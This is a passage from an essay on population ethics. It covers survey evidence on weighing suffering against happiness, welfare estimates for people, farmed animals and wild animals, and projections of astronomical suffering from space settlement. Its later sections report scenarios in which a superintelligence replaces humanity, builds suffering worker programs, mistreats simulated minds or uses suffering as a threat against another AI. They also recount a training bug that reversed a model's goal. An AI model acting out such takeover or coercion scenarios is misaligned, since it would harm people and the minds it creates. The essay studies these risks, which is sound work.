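The closest thing to a lexical result comes from a pilot study of 14 people by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues describe. Participants imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. In another version, ten other people would each get a minute of pleasure. Everyone refused to press the button. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody gave a number below 800. When asked how many people would have to benefit,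 all but one said no number would be enough.

These refusals may have little to do with how bad pain is. Pressing the button means hurting a stranger for other people's enjoyment, and someone could refuse to do that and still think a world with both the pain and the pleasure is better than a world with neither.

The finite ratios would make little difference to Bostrom's bargain. With the earlier illustrative figures for a human galaxy, the loss from sparing the Milky Way is equivalent to a little under one galaxy of hedonium at a weight of 3, about two at a weight of 100, and about nine at a weight of 800, out of 20 billion. Only the answer that no number would be enough could make the loss exceed everything else the machine achieves.

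### Adding people to the world

Benatar's asymmetry implies that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is no improvement. To see whether people agree, Caviola and colleagues asked 157 participants to imagine a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and then to imagine adding one person with a happiness level of +100 or −100. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), adding the happy person scored 5.06 and adding the miserable one scored 3.08, about equally far from the midpoint of 4. Ratings were also symmetrical in a second sample of 369 people, whether the world started out empty or held 10 billion people with neutral lives.

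An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears supports the same conclusion. He asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that the child's future happiness and suffering both mattered, and only 15% thought that suffering alone mattered.

The symmetry is hard to reconcile with the demand for three happy people per unhappy one. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a change to a population differently from the population as a whole. The seven-point scale may also be too crude. Someone who thinks a life of torture is ten times as bad as a life of bliss is good could still rate them 2 and 6, which are equally far from the midpoint.

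An asymmetry did appear when researchers asked 789 people to choose between a smaller civilisation and one ten times larger. When everyone in both was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, they always preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from results like these that ordinary opinion supports giving priority to preventing futures with vast numbers of miserable beings.

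If the pattern is real, it resembles the bounded views on which the value of happiness levels off while the badness of suffering keeps growing. Those are the views on which sparing humanity could cost the most. But participants also cooled towards larger civilisations when everyone's life was neutral, and several mentioned overcrowding, even though the instructions had ruled it out. The neutral case gives a rough way to subtract this dislike of crowds:

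| Sizes compared | Shift towards the larger civilisation when people are happy | Shift towards the smaller one when people are unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 0.23 | 1.16 |

People still give misery more weight than happiness, but the effect of misery now shrinks as the numbers grow. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that concern about misery keeps rising with scale while interest in happiness fades.

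### How bad would extinction be?

Most people think human extinction would be bad. In a survey of 183 Americans, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% thought so. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, got somewhat lower figures between 2022 and 2024, when they offered "neither good nor bad" as an answer:

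| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, 2022 | 69% | 25% | 7% |
| 143 people in China, 2023 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 251 Americans, 2024 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

The 7% to 9% of participants who called extinction good do not necessarily hold suffering-focused views, since some may have been thinking of the environment, for instance. Those who called it bad could still hold such views, because most participants pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. On average, though, people considered extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, which concern the absence of people afterwards and not only how people die.

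But people don't think of that absence first. Schubert and colleagues borrowed a test from Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference in badness was greater. Those who mainly count deaths should choose the first gap, between no catastrophe and 80% dying, while those who mainly care about humanity's lost future should choose the second, between 80% and everyone dying. The table shows how many people in large British and American samples chose the second gap, depending on what they had read.

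| What participants read | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a far better future | 77% | 67% |

People whose main cause was reducing existential risk answered differently: 86% chose the gap between 80% and 100% even without a prompt.

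The large effect of promising a wonderful future suggests that many people think extinction is worse if the future would have been good. In the survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse. None of the versions described a future full of misery, so they don't show how many people would still regret losing such a future. That result would have been more relevant to suffering-focused views.

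### AI professionals who would accept replacement

People who build AI might have different attitudes from the public. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay warning about utilitarians at AI companies, the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch estimates that roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept AI replacing humanity because they think it will be morally better than people and will improve the universe. He estimates that about another 5% think AI will be fitter for survival and that humans should accept extinction, the eventual fate of nearly all species.

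These are one researcher's estimates, and AI Frontiers describes no survey behind them. They also don't cover how many AI professionals want to prevent suffering. Someone who hopes for morally superior successors wants them to fill the universe, whereas a strict negative utilitarian would prefer an empty universe if those successors would suffer at all.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey of researchers' worries, which included misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). The survey can't confirm or refute Critch's numbers, since a researcher may be unworried about extinction simply because it seems unlikely.

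### When is an intuition a bias?

Each of these results could be attributed to a bias. Metzinger's "existence bias" would explain why most people call extinction bad, and a general tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones would explain why they require extra happiness to outweigh suffering. Evolution could have produced both biases. Caviola and colleagues note that failing to avoid a danger can kill, while missing a pleasure rarely does, so natural selection may have made people give priority to avoiding suffering. If an evolutionary explanation is reason to dismiss the wish to survive, it would also be reason to dismiss the priority of suffering.

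A charge of bias is more convincing if people's answers change with something they consider irrelevant, or conflict with a principle they accept. In one experiment, 245 people compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 with another that had the same 1,000 people and 1,000 more at −90. On average they preferred the larger one, although it contained nearly twice as much misery. When asked about the general principle, however, participants said it was bad to add unhappy people, even if they were less unhappy than the average. Their preference for a better average had apparently led them to an answer that conflicted with this principle.

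The way a question is asked can matter just as much. Coleman and colleagues asked one American sample about extinction on its own, and 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it among eight issues, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Some participants also misunderstand the numbers. In one of the experiments on population size, 159 of 622 recruits gave the wrong meaning for zero on the happiness scale, and 96 of them thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded them, but even people who understand the scale may not grasp the size of large populations. In a study of scope neglect, people offered roughly the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Similar insensitivity could make participants underrate happiness or suffering on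 a very large scale.

There is less evidence that a preference for existence itself distorts the answers. Participants did think that adding a neutral person slightly improved a world of a million people, with an average score of 4.23. But the score was only 4.04 for a world of 10 billion, and adjusting for this preference did not change the symmetry between adding happy people and adding miserable ones. All these participants were American, and the Unjournal's evaluation recommended repeating the experiment in other countries to see whether answers vary with living conditions.

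Participants also gave 100 as the median ideal size for a civilisation of unhappy people, even though zero would have avoided all the misery. This could reflect attachment to existence, but asking for a civilisation's ideal size may discourage people from answering zero.

*Unpicking extinction* summarises a different reason for caution, from the philosopher James Lenman. He argues that our intuitions about survival formed around stories roughly as long as a human life, so we should be suspicious of extending them much further without a more impersonal basis. His argument would weaken confidence that humanity must last for billions of years, but it gives no reason to think its disappearance would be good.

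Even a stable, unbiased majority could be wrong about morality. In a forum discussion of *The psychology of population ethics*, one reader likened deferring to public opinion to saying that "500 million Elvis fans can't be wrong". Surveys are more useful for checking claims about what people believe. Mogensen doubted that most people think a tortured life outweighs any number of good ones, and the average answer in the experiment on torture and love supports his doubt.

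## Estimates of welfare on Earth: people, farmed animals and wild animals

The people in those surveys judged imaginary populations whose happiness the researchers had fixed. Judging the real world requires estimates of how well people and animals live. Strict negative utilitarians, and probably people with a lexical threshold view, can call the world net negative without such estimates because it contains torture victims. For classical utilitarians and people with a weighted view, whether the world is net negative depends on the balance of happiness and suffering, which differs greatly between people, farmed animals and wild animals.

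### How people rate their own lives

The polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 people a year in each country to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) averaged the answers from 2023 to 2025 for 147 countries. Finland came first with 7.8. The United States scored 6.8, China 6.1, India 4.5 and Afghanistan, in last place, 1.4. The average was above 5 in 101 countries.

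No step on the ladder marks the point below which a life is worse than nothing. If that point is 5, the average life in India falls slightly below it, but if it is 2, Afghanistan is the only country where the average life does.

Gallup also asks whether people felt certain emotions. The positive list covers laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting, and the negative list covers worry, sadness and anger. Positive emotions are about twice as common. If they were also equally intense, a view that counts suffering more than twice as much as happiness would give humanity a negative total. But people answer only yes or no, so a day of mild worry counts the same as a day of terror, and the negative list leaves out physical pain.

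Studies of single moments give gloomier results. *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022), a blog post that draws on MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that researchers asked people whether they would skip to the end of whatever they were doing if the outcome would be the same. They chose to skip about 40% of their waking hours. In a small pilot by Metzinger, students' phones vibrated at random times and the students said whether they would relive the moment just before. *Narrative Self-Deception* reports that they would not have relived 72% of those moments, though Metzinger accepted that his data were not significant.

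Neither result shows that suffering predominates. Someone might skip a dull train journey that causes her no distress, or decline to relive a pleasant breakfast because she wants to get on with her day.

### Benatar's case against self-reports

Benatar thinks people rate their lives too highly. In *No life is good* (2011), he argued that they remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, expect too much of the future, and mostly believe their lives are better than average. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook troubles that everybody shares.

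He accepted that people could exaggerate how good their lives are and still have good lives, so he offered separate reasons to think that no life is good. Pain can last for years, while intense pleasure is brief. An injury can happen in a second and never heal. Desires usually go unmet for a while, and when people satisfy them, new ones soon follow. People know only a tiny fraction of what there is to know. Almost nobody would accept an hour of the worst pain for an hour of the greatest pleasure.

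The philosopher Iddo Landau replied in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives* (2021) that the biases are too mild to make self-reports worthless. He cited psychologists who find that people's expectations are somewhat rosy but still track reality, so a person who calls her life excellent probably has a good one. Landau also found a tension in Benatar's evidence. Benatar appeals to research suggesting that lottery winners and people who become paraplegic return to their old level of happiness. But if people mainly judge their lives by comparing themselves with others, such changes should have a lasting effect on how happy they are.

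Landau pointed out that the imbalance between pain and pleasure concerns what could happen in a life, not what does. Even if the worst pain is worse than the best pleasure is good, a life with many strong pleasures and a few brief pains is still good. He also rejected the comparison with perfect knowledge, arguing that Warren Buffett isn't poor just because he owns far less than everything on Earth.

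Sušnik (2020), in *Why would very bad lives be worth continuing?*, questioned whether Benatar applies one standard throughout. Benatar measures human lives against a perfect life and finds them all very bad, but he also thinks some are worth continuing. If he used the same standard for both judgements, it is hard to see how any life could count as worth continuing.

Much of Benatar's case is also irrelevant to suffering-focused views, because falling short of perfection, for example by not knowing everything, isn't suffering. His points about chronic pain and frustration are relevant, but they don't show how common those experiences are.

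Landau set out to show that some lives are good, which refutes Benatar but leaves open whether the misery of the worst-off outweighs the happiness of everyone else. If suffering and happiness count equally, the survey data make a positive total for humanity more likely than a negative one, but if suffering counts even three times as much, the data can't settle whether the total is positive or negative.

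### Two experts and 30 billion chickens

Farms held roughly 30 billion chickens in 2021, about four for every person alive. They also hold about a billion pigs and, according to estimates from the late 2010s, around 110 billion fish and around 140 billion shrimp and prawns. The fish and shrimp figures are rough because official statistics record total weight, which researchers divide by the weight of a typical animal.

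Chickens can't rate their own lives, so people who know how farms treat them have to do it. Bailey Norwood, an agricultural economist, and Sara Shields, an animal welfare scientist, each rated the lives of farmed animals on a scale from −10 to 10:

| Animal | Norwood | Shields |
|---|---|---|
| Hens kept in cages for eggs | −8 | −7 |
| Chickens raised for meat | 3 | −8 |

The two experts nearly agree about caged hens but are 11 points apart on chickens raised for meat. The average of their ratings for meat chickens is −2.5, which neither expert believes. It is also unclear from the ratings whether they disagree about what happens to the birds or about how much the same injuries matter. Two experts are too few to show what specialists in general think.

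Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that animal welfare science has studied pain and distress far more than pleasure. Expert ratings based on that research could miss much of what is good in an animal's life, even with more experts.

To compare chickens with people, one also needs each species' welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states that an animal can experience. If a human's range is 1, estimates from Rethink Priorities give the following totals:

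| Group | Number alive | Welfare range | Equivalent number of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 billion | 1 | 8 billion |
| Chickens | 30 billion | 0.33 | 10 billion |
| Farmed fish | 110 billion | 0.056 | 6 billion |
| Farmed shrimp and prawns | 140 billion | 0.031 | 4 billion |
| Pigs | 1 billion | 0.52 | 0.5 billion |

On these estimates, farmed animals have more than twice humanity's total capacity for welfare. Whether they cancel out human happiness depends on how well they live. If the average person's life rates 5 on the same scale, 8 billion people contribute 40 billion points. If all chickens are counted as meat chickens, they contribute about −80 billion points with Shields's rating, making the combined total negative. With Norwood's rating, they add 30 billion, and the total is positive.

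The welfare ranges matter just as much. If a chicken's range were a hundredth of a human's instead of a third, even Shields's rating would subtract only about 2.4 billion points. *Weighing Animal Worth* objects that people who choose to research such weights already care a great deal about animals, and predicts that researchers who didn't would reach results much less favourable to animals. This worry is reasonable, but people who eat chicken have a motive to err in the other direction, so it is better to try a wide range of weights than to settle on a low one.

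### Most young animals die early

Wild animals could outweigh both people and farmed animals. There are perhaps 500 billion wild mammals and birds, hundreds of trillions of fish and about 10<sup>18</sup> insects, or more than 100 million per person.

The usual argument that these animals have bad lives on balance starts from how they reproduce. In a stable population, each pair of parents leaves an average of two offspring that survive to reproduce. If a pair of fish produces 1,000 young, 998 of them don't survive to reproduce. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made this argument in 1995, and the philosopher Oscar Horta developed it in 2010, pointing to species that lay thousands or tens of thousands of eggs. *The importance of wild-animal suffering* (Tomasik, 2015) adds disease, hunger, cold and the fear of predators, and concludes that suffering plausibly outweighs happiness in nature.

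However, counting deaths can be misleading. Suppose the 998 young fish each live for one day and the two survivors each live for five years. The survivors then account for nearly four-fifths of the fish's total time alive. For suffering to predominate, the 998 short lives would have to be bad enough to outweigh the two long ones, or the long ones would have to be bad too. The argument also depends on newly hatched fish being able to suffer.

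### Ng's model and its correction

Ng tried to support the conclusion with a model of evolution. In the model, suffering and enjoyment help animals reproduce by punishing failure and rewarding success, but producing either feeling uses up resources. Let *n* be the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds. Each successful animal feels enjoyment *E*, which costs *C<sub>E</sub>*, and each failing animal feels suffering *S*, which costs *C<sub>S</sub>*. Evolution makes the gap between success and failure as large as it can within a fixed budget:

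maximise *E*(*C<sub>E</sub>*) + *S*(*C<sub>S</sub>*), subject to *C<sub>E</sub>* + *nC<sub>S</sub>* = *M*

When failure is common, suffering uses a lot of resources because so many animals feel it, so evolution makes it milder. If *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds, then at the best allocation, one more unit of resources would add *n* times as much suffering as enjoyment. Ng assumed that both feelings follow the same concave curve, so each additional unit of resources produces less feeling than the last. He concluded that total suffering, *nS*, must exceed total enjoyment, *E*, where *S* is the suffering of each animal that fails.

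In 2019, Ng and the economist Zach Groff found that this doesn't follow. Their paper *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* gave a counterexample in which the amount of feeling is the cost raised to the power of 3/4. The table shows the results for this and two other powers when ten animals fail for each one that succeeds. All three curves are concave.

| Feeling equals cost to the power of | Suffering of each failing animal, if each successful animal's enjoyment is 1 | Total suffering, if total enjoyment is 1 |
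|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Ng's conclusion holds in the first case and fails in the other two. Groff and Ng showed that suffering is certain to predominate if the function's square is also concave, which here means a power below 1/2. Nobody has evidence about whether real animals meet this condition.

*Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* also tries a logarithmic curve, because perception often works that way. People can tell a 10 cm line from an 11 cm one, but not a 100 cm line from a 101 cm one. The result then depends on how intensely a species can feel. A formula in the appendix combines this intensity and the budget into a single number. With ten failures per success, suffering predominates when that number is above about 1.35, and enjoyment predominates below that. If the logarithmic guess is right, animals with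 more intense experiences are more likely to have bad lives on balance.

As Groff stressed in the blog post *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019), the correction doesn't show that happiness outweighs suffering in nature. Groff also observed that many writings on wild animals had relied on Ng's result, often by citing several sources that all went back to the same paper. The belief therefore had much less support than its defenders thought.

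Gloor worries that people will now make the opposite mistake and assume that evolution has made common kinds of suffering less intense. In *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026), he accepts that this may have happened to adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little from protecting an injured leg. Most baby sea turtles also die young, but the survivors need their limbs for decades, so natural selection should favor a full capacity for pain from the start. A predator's bite may therefore hurt a hatchling as much as it would hurt an animal that is rarely bitten.

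Hunger and fear don't fit the model well either. They make an animal act immediately, so they can't fade just because they are common. An animal that got used to hunger would stop looking for food. Parasites and arthritis can also cause pain long after it has stopped being useful. Gloor notes that evolution doesn't eliminate such pain if the animal can still reproduce, whereas an animal in permanent bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to do to survive.

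These points make a negative balance somewhat more plausible, but they too are drawn from general principles. Gloor recommends either remaining uncertain or closely studying the lives of representative animals. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, denies that anyone could prove that suffering predominates.

### Which animals feel anything?

Estimates for insects depend on whether insects have feelings. Veit (2025), in *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, notes that Darwin published a book about emotions in people and animals in 1872, but that scientists paid little attention to animal emotions while behaviourism, which studies behaviour instead of inner states, dominated psychology. Interest has grown again in recent decades, but theories of consciousness still differ widely on which animals are conscious.

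The philosopher Jeff Sebo thinks that nobody can currently rule out that insects, or even microbes, can feel. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) assumes that animals with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare, but points out that small animals could still have more welfare in total. There are 125 million insects per person, so even if there is only a 10% chance that insects feel, and those that feel have a ten-millionth of a human's capacity for welfare, insects have slightly more expected capacity in total than humanity.

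Insect welfare could therefore determine whether the world is net negative, although this doesn't make insects' total welfare negative. Their welfare is also among the hardest to estimate. The human data suggest a positive balance when happiness and suffering are weighted equally, and caged hens almost certainly have bad lives, but neither finding settles whether total welfare on Earth is positive or negative.

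### What humanity adds and what it removes

The world can be net negative even if humanity makes it better. Suppose that without people, wild animals would have a total welfare of −100. With people, there are fewer wild animals and their total is −70, while people contribute 10 and farmed animals −20. The overall total is then −80, which is better than −100. If farmed animals contributed −60 instead, the total would be −120, and humanity would make the world worse.

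Tomasik (2016), in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, tried to estimate humanity's net effect on animal suffering, starting with mammals and birds. He supposed that people have reduced their wild populations by about 10%, or 50 billion animals. He compared this with 24 billion farmed animals and assumed that each suffers about twice as much as a wild one. They therefore count as 48 billion wild animals, and the two effects roughly cancel. With the larger chicken flocks of 2021, farmed animals would count as about 70 billion wild ones, and humanity would be adding suffering.

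Including insects changes the result. If people have reduced insect numbers by 10%, then 10<sup>17</sup> fewer insects are alive at any time, or about 14 million fewer for each person. Tomasik compared this reduction with livestock, weighting animals in proportion to either their neurons or their body mass.

| What counts | Suffering on farms | Suffering that humanity prevents in the wild | Net effect of humanity |
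|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds only | equivalent to 48 to 70 billion wild animals | 50 billion wild animals | none, or more suffering |
| Livestock and insects, by neurons | equivalent to 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> insects | 10<sup>17</sup> insects | much less suffering |
| Livestock and insects, by body mass | equivalent to 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> insects from cattle alone | 10<sup>17</sup> insects | close to none |

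Tomasik assumed that, brain size aside, a year on a farm is five times as bad for a chicken as a year in the wild is for an insect. With his figure of 20 billion farmed birds, farmed chickens suffer more in total than wild insects only if an insect counts for less than about a millionth of a chicken.

A chicken has roughly 2,500 times as many neurons as an insect, so weighting by neurons makes an insect count for 1/2,500 of a chicken, far more than a millionth. *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* considers a more flexible rule, which raises the number of neurons to some power. At a power of 1/2, an insect counts for 1/50 of a chicken. A weight of a millionth would require a power of nearly 1.8, which means that welfare would have to grow much faster than the number of neurons. Someone who is confident that insects feel nothing can ignore them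 altogether.

This reasoning can overturn ordinary judgements about food. Livestock grazing takes up 26% of the world's ice-free land, and *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering* argues that beef production in particular may prevent more suffering among wild animals than it causes among cattle. This conclusion depends on the assumption that grazing reduces the number of small animals.

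The size of the decline is uncertain. A widely used index of vertebrate populations fell by about half in 40 years, but it averages the percentage change in each population. If lions fall from 5,000 to 4,500, tigers from 500 to 100 and bears from 50 to 5, the average decline is 60%, but the total number of animals falls by 17%. For insects, traps in one German nature reserve caught 78% less by weight in 2013 than in 1989, while traps in southern England recorded no significant decline between 1970 and 2002. These traps mostly catch flying insects, so they provide little evidence about the mites and springtails in the soil.

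Tomasik chose 10% to be cautious, and two indirect checks give somewhat lower numbers. Forests have shrunk from about 46% of the land to 31%, and if they hold 50% more insects per hectare than other land, this loss alone would reduce insects by 6%. Changes in land use are also estimated to have cut plant growth, which feeds nearly all animals, by about 5%. If animals are weighted by their number of neurons, even a 1% decline would prevent more suffering than farms cause. But if people have increased the number of small animals, for instance in the soil, humanity adds to suffering both on farms and in the wild. Tomasik acknowledged that even the direction of the effect needs more research.

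Preventing insects from existing is also an improvement only on some views. A strict negative utilitarian would favor it because it removes suffering, even if the insects would have been happy overall, provided that insects don't die more painfully as a result. A classical utilitarian would favor it only if their lives are bad on balance, which Ng's model failed to establish. Someone who gives suffering enough weight can agree with the strict negative utilitarian even if the typical insect enjoys more than it suffers.

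Humanity's current effects may therefore be good from a suffering-focused standpoint, not counting any animals that people might take to other planets. But these estimates compare the present world with one where people are gone and forests grow back. A superintelligence that turned everything into hedonium would leave no forests, and one whose only goal was to end suffering would not let wild animals return. Compared with an Earth that has neither people nor animals, a preserve with farms and forests would add suffering, even if its inhabitants limited the number of insects.

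## Projections of suffering if humanity spreads: animals and digital minds

The amount of suffering on Earth today is a poor guide to how much there would be if humans settled the whole galaxy. On a weighted view, ordinary human misery is far too small to make a preserve a large moral loss, so such a loss would have to come from something else that people add to the galaxy. The two main candidates are wild animals on other planets and digital minds, which are computer systems that have experiences. Projections about both rest on some physics, some expert opinion and a great deal of speculation.

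### Fates worse than extinction

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that s-risks, which it defines as risks of suffering vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far, are about as important to work on as the risk of human extinction. It starts from the premise that some fates are worse than death. Most of the seriously ill hospital patients in one study it cites thought that being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube, would be worse than dying. A civilisation might likewise survive in conditions worse than extinction.

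Sotala and Gloor described three such outcomes:

- Astronomical suffering: at some point, part of the population suffers so terribly that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- Net suffering: at some point, more people have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones.
- Pan-generational net suffering: the miserable lives outnumber the happy ones even when everyone who will ever live is counted.

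In a civilisation of 10 trillion people where 99% are happy and 1% live in torment, 100 billion people are tormented, about twelve times the number of people alive today. A classical utilitarian would regret the torment but could accept it because so many others are happy. They might even accept a period in which most people were miserable, if enough happy lives followed. The pan-generational outcome is the only one they would want to avoid under all circumstances. On many suffering-focused views, the torment of the 1% is enough to make this civilisation worse than no civilisation at all.

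A superintelligence with no rivals could prevent nearly all such outcomes. Without one, competition might produce them even though nobody wanted them. Bostrom imagined an economy in which most minds are uploaded workers, and pointed out that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. But as Sotala and Gloor observed, his prediction depends on economic pressure happening to favour what is good for the workers.

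A superintelligence could also cause astronomical suffering itself. It might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were the most efficient way to control them. It might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious and then mistreat or delete them, which Bostrom called mind crime. Or it might have goals that closely resemble human values but contain a terrible mistake. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it caused "improper" dreams, and a machine that learned values from history could also put something pointless ahead of relieving pain.

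Even a classical utilitarian machine might create digital minds that suffer. Bostrom once estimated that 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives are lost with every second of delay in settling space. A machine that took this estimate literally might send out probes run by suffering programs if designing painless ones would take longer.

Much of this danger would exist whether or not humanity was preserved, since a superintelligence could use suffering workers to build hedonium in either case. The preserve adds only the suffering that people cause, or that the superintelligence causes on their behalf. In one of Sotala and Gloor's scenarios, which closely resembles the preserve, the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor thought this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty somewhere.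 The same would presumably be true of a Milky Way in which people could do whatever they liked.

Sotala and Gloor called s-risks comparable in probability to extinction, but supported this with possible causes and historical parallels rather than a calculation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, a later survey of the same field, describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction, partly because there is no direct evidence for them and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering.

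### By-products, cruelty and neglect

The guide sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental suffering is a by-product of people or machines pursuing another goal. Agential suffering is inflicted on purpose. Natural suffering happens without anyone's intervention, as when a parasite kills a bird.

History gives the most support to projections of incidental suffering. Slaveholders mainly wanted labour, and farmers who cage hens want cheap eggs. The number of land animals killed for meat rose to about 70 billion a year by 2020, while human life was probably improving on average. Technology can therefore make people better off while greatly increasing suffering, as long as those who suffer have no say.

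Deliberate cruelty is rarer, but it could be worse for each victim. Psychologists find that sadism tends to accompany psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy causing pain may be unusually good at gaining power. Retribution is a more common motive than sadism. Many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them, and a ruler with advanced technology could keep prisoners alive to punish them indefinitely.

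Machines might also cause suffering on purpose. Two AI systems in conflict might create it as a threat, just as armies harm civilians to force a surrender. A small mistake in training could also reverse a machine's goal. OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible. Nobody was hurt, but the guide gives this as a small example of a "near miss". A system designed to minimise suffering may be only one error away from maximising it, which is unlikely to happen by accident in a system whose goals don't involve suffering.

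Natural suffering is different because it might exist without humanity. The Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, and some may already have animals that starve and fall ill. Future people might not help these animals because they have other priorities, value untouched nature or fear making things worse. Removing humanity from the galaxy would prevent any suffering people would have caused there, but it would not help these animals. If people chose to help them, the preserve could even be better than an unattended galaxy. That is only a weak argument for keeping people, though, because a superintelligence could help the animals by itself.

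### Taking wild animals to other planets

If people settle other planets, they may want to take nature with them. *wild animal welfare in the far future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an estimate of roughly 300 million habitable planets in the Milky Way. If people terraformed them all (altered them to resemble Earth) and each came to hold as many animals as Earth does now, the galaxy would have more than 10<sup>20</sup> wild mammals and birds and about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> insects.

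Nobody knows whether wild animals on Earth experience more suffering than enjoyment, so a classical utilitarian can't say whether 300 million copies of Earth's wildlife would be very good or very bad. A strict negative utilitarian would judge them very bad, because each copy adds suffering that the animals' enjoyment can't offset.

Life could also spread to places where no people go. In directed panspermia, people send microbes to a lifeless planet and leave them to evolve. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) describes a possible method. Lasers shine on a lightweight probe's sail to accelerate it, and a magnetic or electric sail slows it near its target, where it releases the microbes. This would be much easier than sending people because there is no crew to keep alive. Scientists are already developing probes to explore nearby stars, and the first could fly within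 a generation.

The case for spreading life beyond Earth is that Earth will become too hot for life in 1 to 3.5 billion years, whereas some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions. Life may be rare in the galaxy, and humanity may be the only species on Earth that will ever be able to spread it. If people might soon destroy themselves, that is a reason to hurry. Sivula asks readers to imagine the last person alive, who could save some other living things with moderate effort but lets them all die out painlessly. Most people would think she did something wrong, although no human being is worse off.

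Sivula also argued from uncertainty about whether more life is always better, each addition matters less than the one before, or extra life makes no difference. Seeding would be good on the first two views and would only waste resources on the third. Sivula thought that no reasonable view forbids creating life, other things being equal. But the argument leaves out views on which creating a life that contains suffering is bad, such as strict negative utilitarianism and Benatar's view. If one of these is right, seeding could do far more harm than wasting resources.

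Sivula also considered suffering, and warned that seeding might be a moral disaster if most young animals on seeded planets died early, as they do on Earth. Sivula concluded that humanity should wait to seed planets until research shows whether suffering predominates in nature and whether seeded planets could avoid it.

The philosopher Gary O'Brien is more critical in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022). He points out that Earth is the only known example of a planet with life, so there is no reason to expect animals elsewhere to suffer less. Evolution also favours scarcity and conflict, which tend to bring suffering. And he thinks expecting somewhat more pleasure than pain is not enough to justify creating a world of sentient beings. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a more recent draft paper that discusses his arguments, adds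 that evolution selects for pain because it is effective at steering animals away from danger.

The draft also answers the common objection that anyone who opposes creating wild animals should want to kill the ones on Earth. It replies by analogy that someone can think it wrong to conceive a child they intend to abandon without thinking that anyone should kill orphans. This reply works for people who see a moral difference between killing and not creating, but not for strict negative utilitarians, who judge both only by their effects.

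Waiting is attractive because people could still seed a planet later, whereas nobody could remove life once it had spread across one. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, therefore called for a temporary moratorium until researchers can predict the long-term results. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, a short popular version, Sandberg contrasted the view that welfare is what matters, on which a planet is better left lifeless if evolution would bring more suffering than happiness, with the biocentrist view that life is valuable for its own sake. He left open which view is right and suggested waiting for better answers, but warned that people can't wait too long because changes in the universe limit the time available.

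### Would an advanced civilisation bother?

The strongest reason to expect wildlife in space is that some people value it for its own sake. In *greening the universe*, the environmental philosopher Andrea Owe makes a "deeply environmental case for space expansion", in which nonhuman life is part of the purpose. Even a civilisation with only a slight preference for wildlife might put it on planets that it couldn't use for anything else. People might also want to walk in real forests, and designs for large space stations already include farms. One such design, the Bernal sphere, has a separate section for animals.

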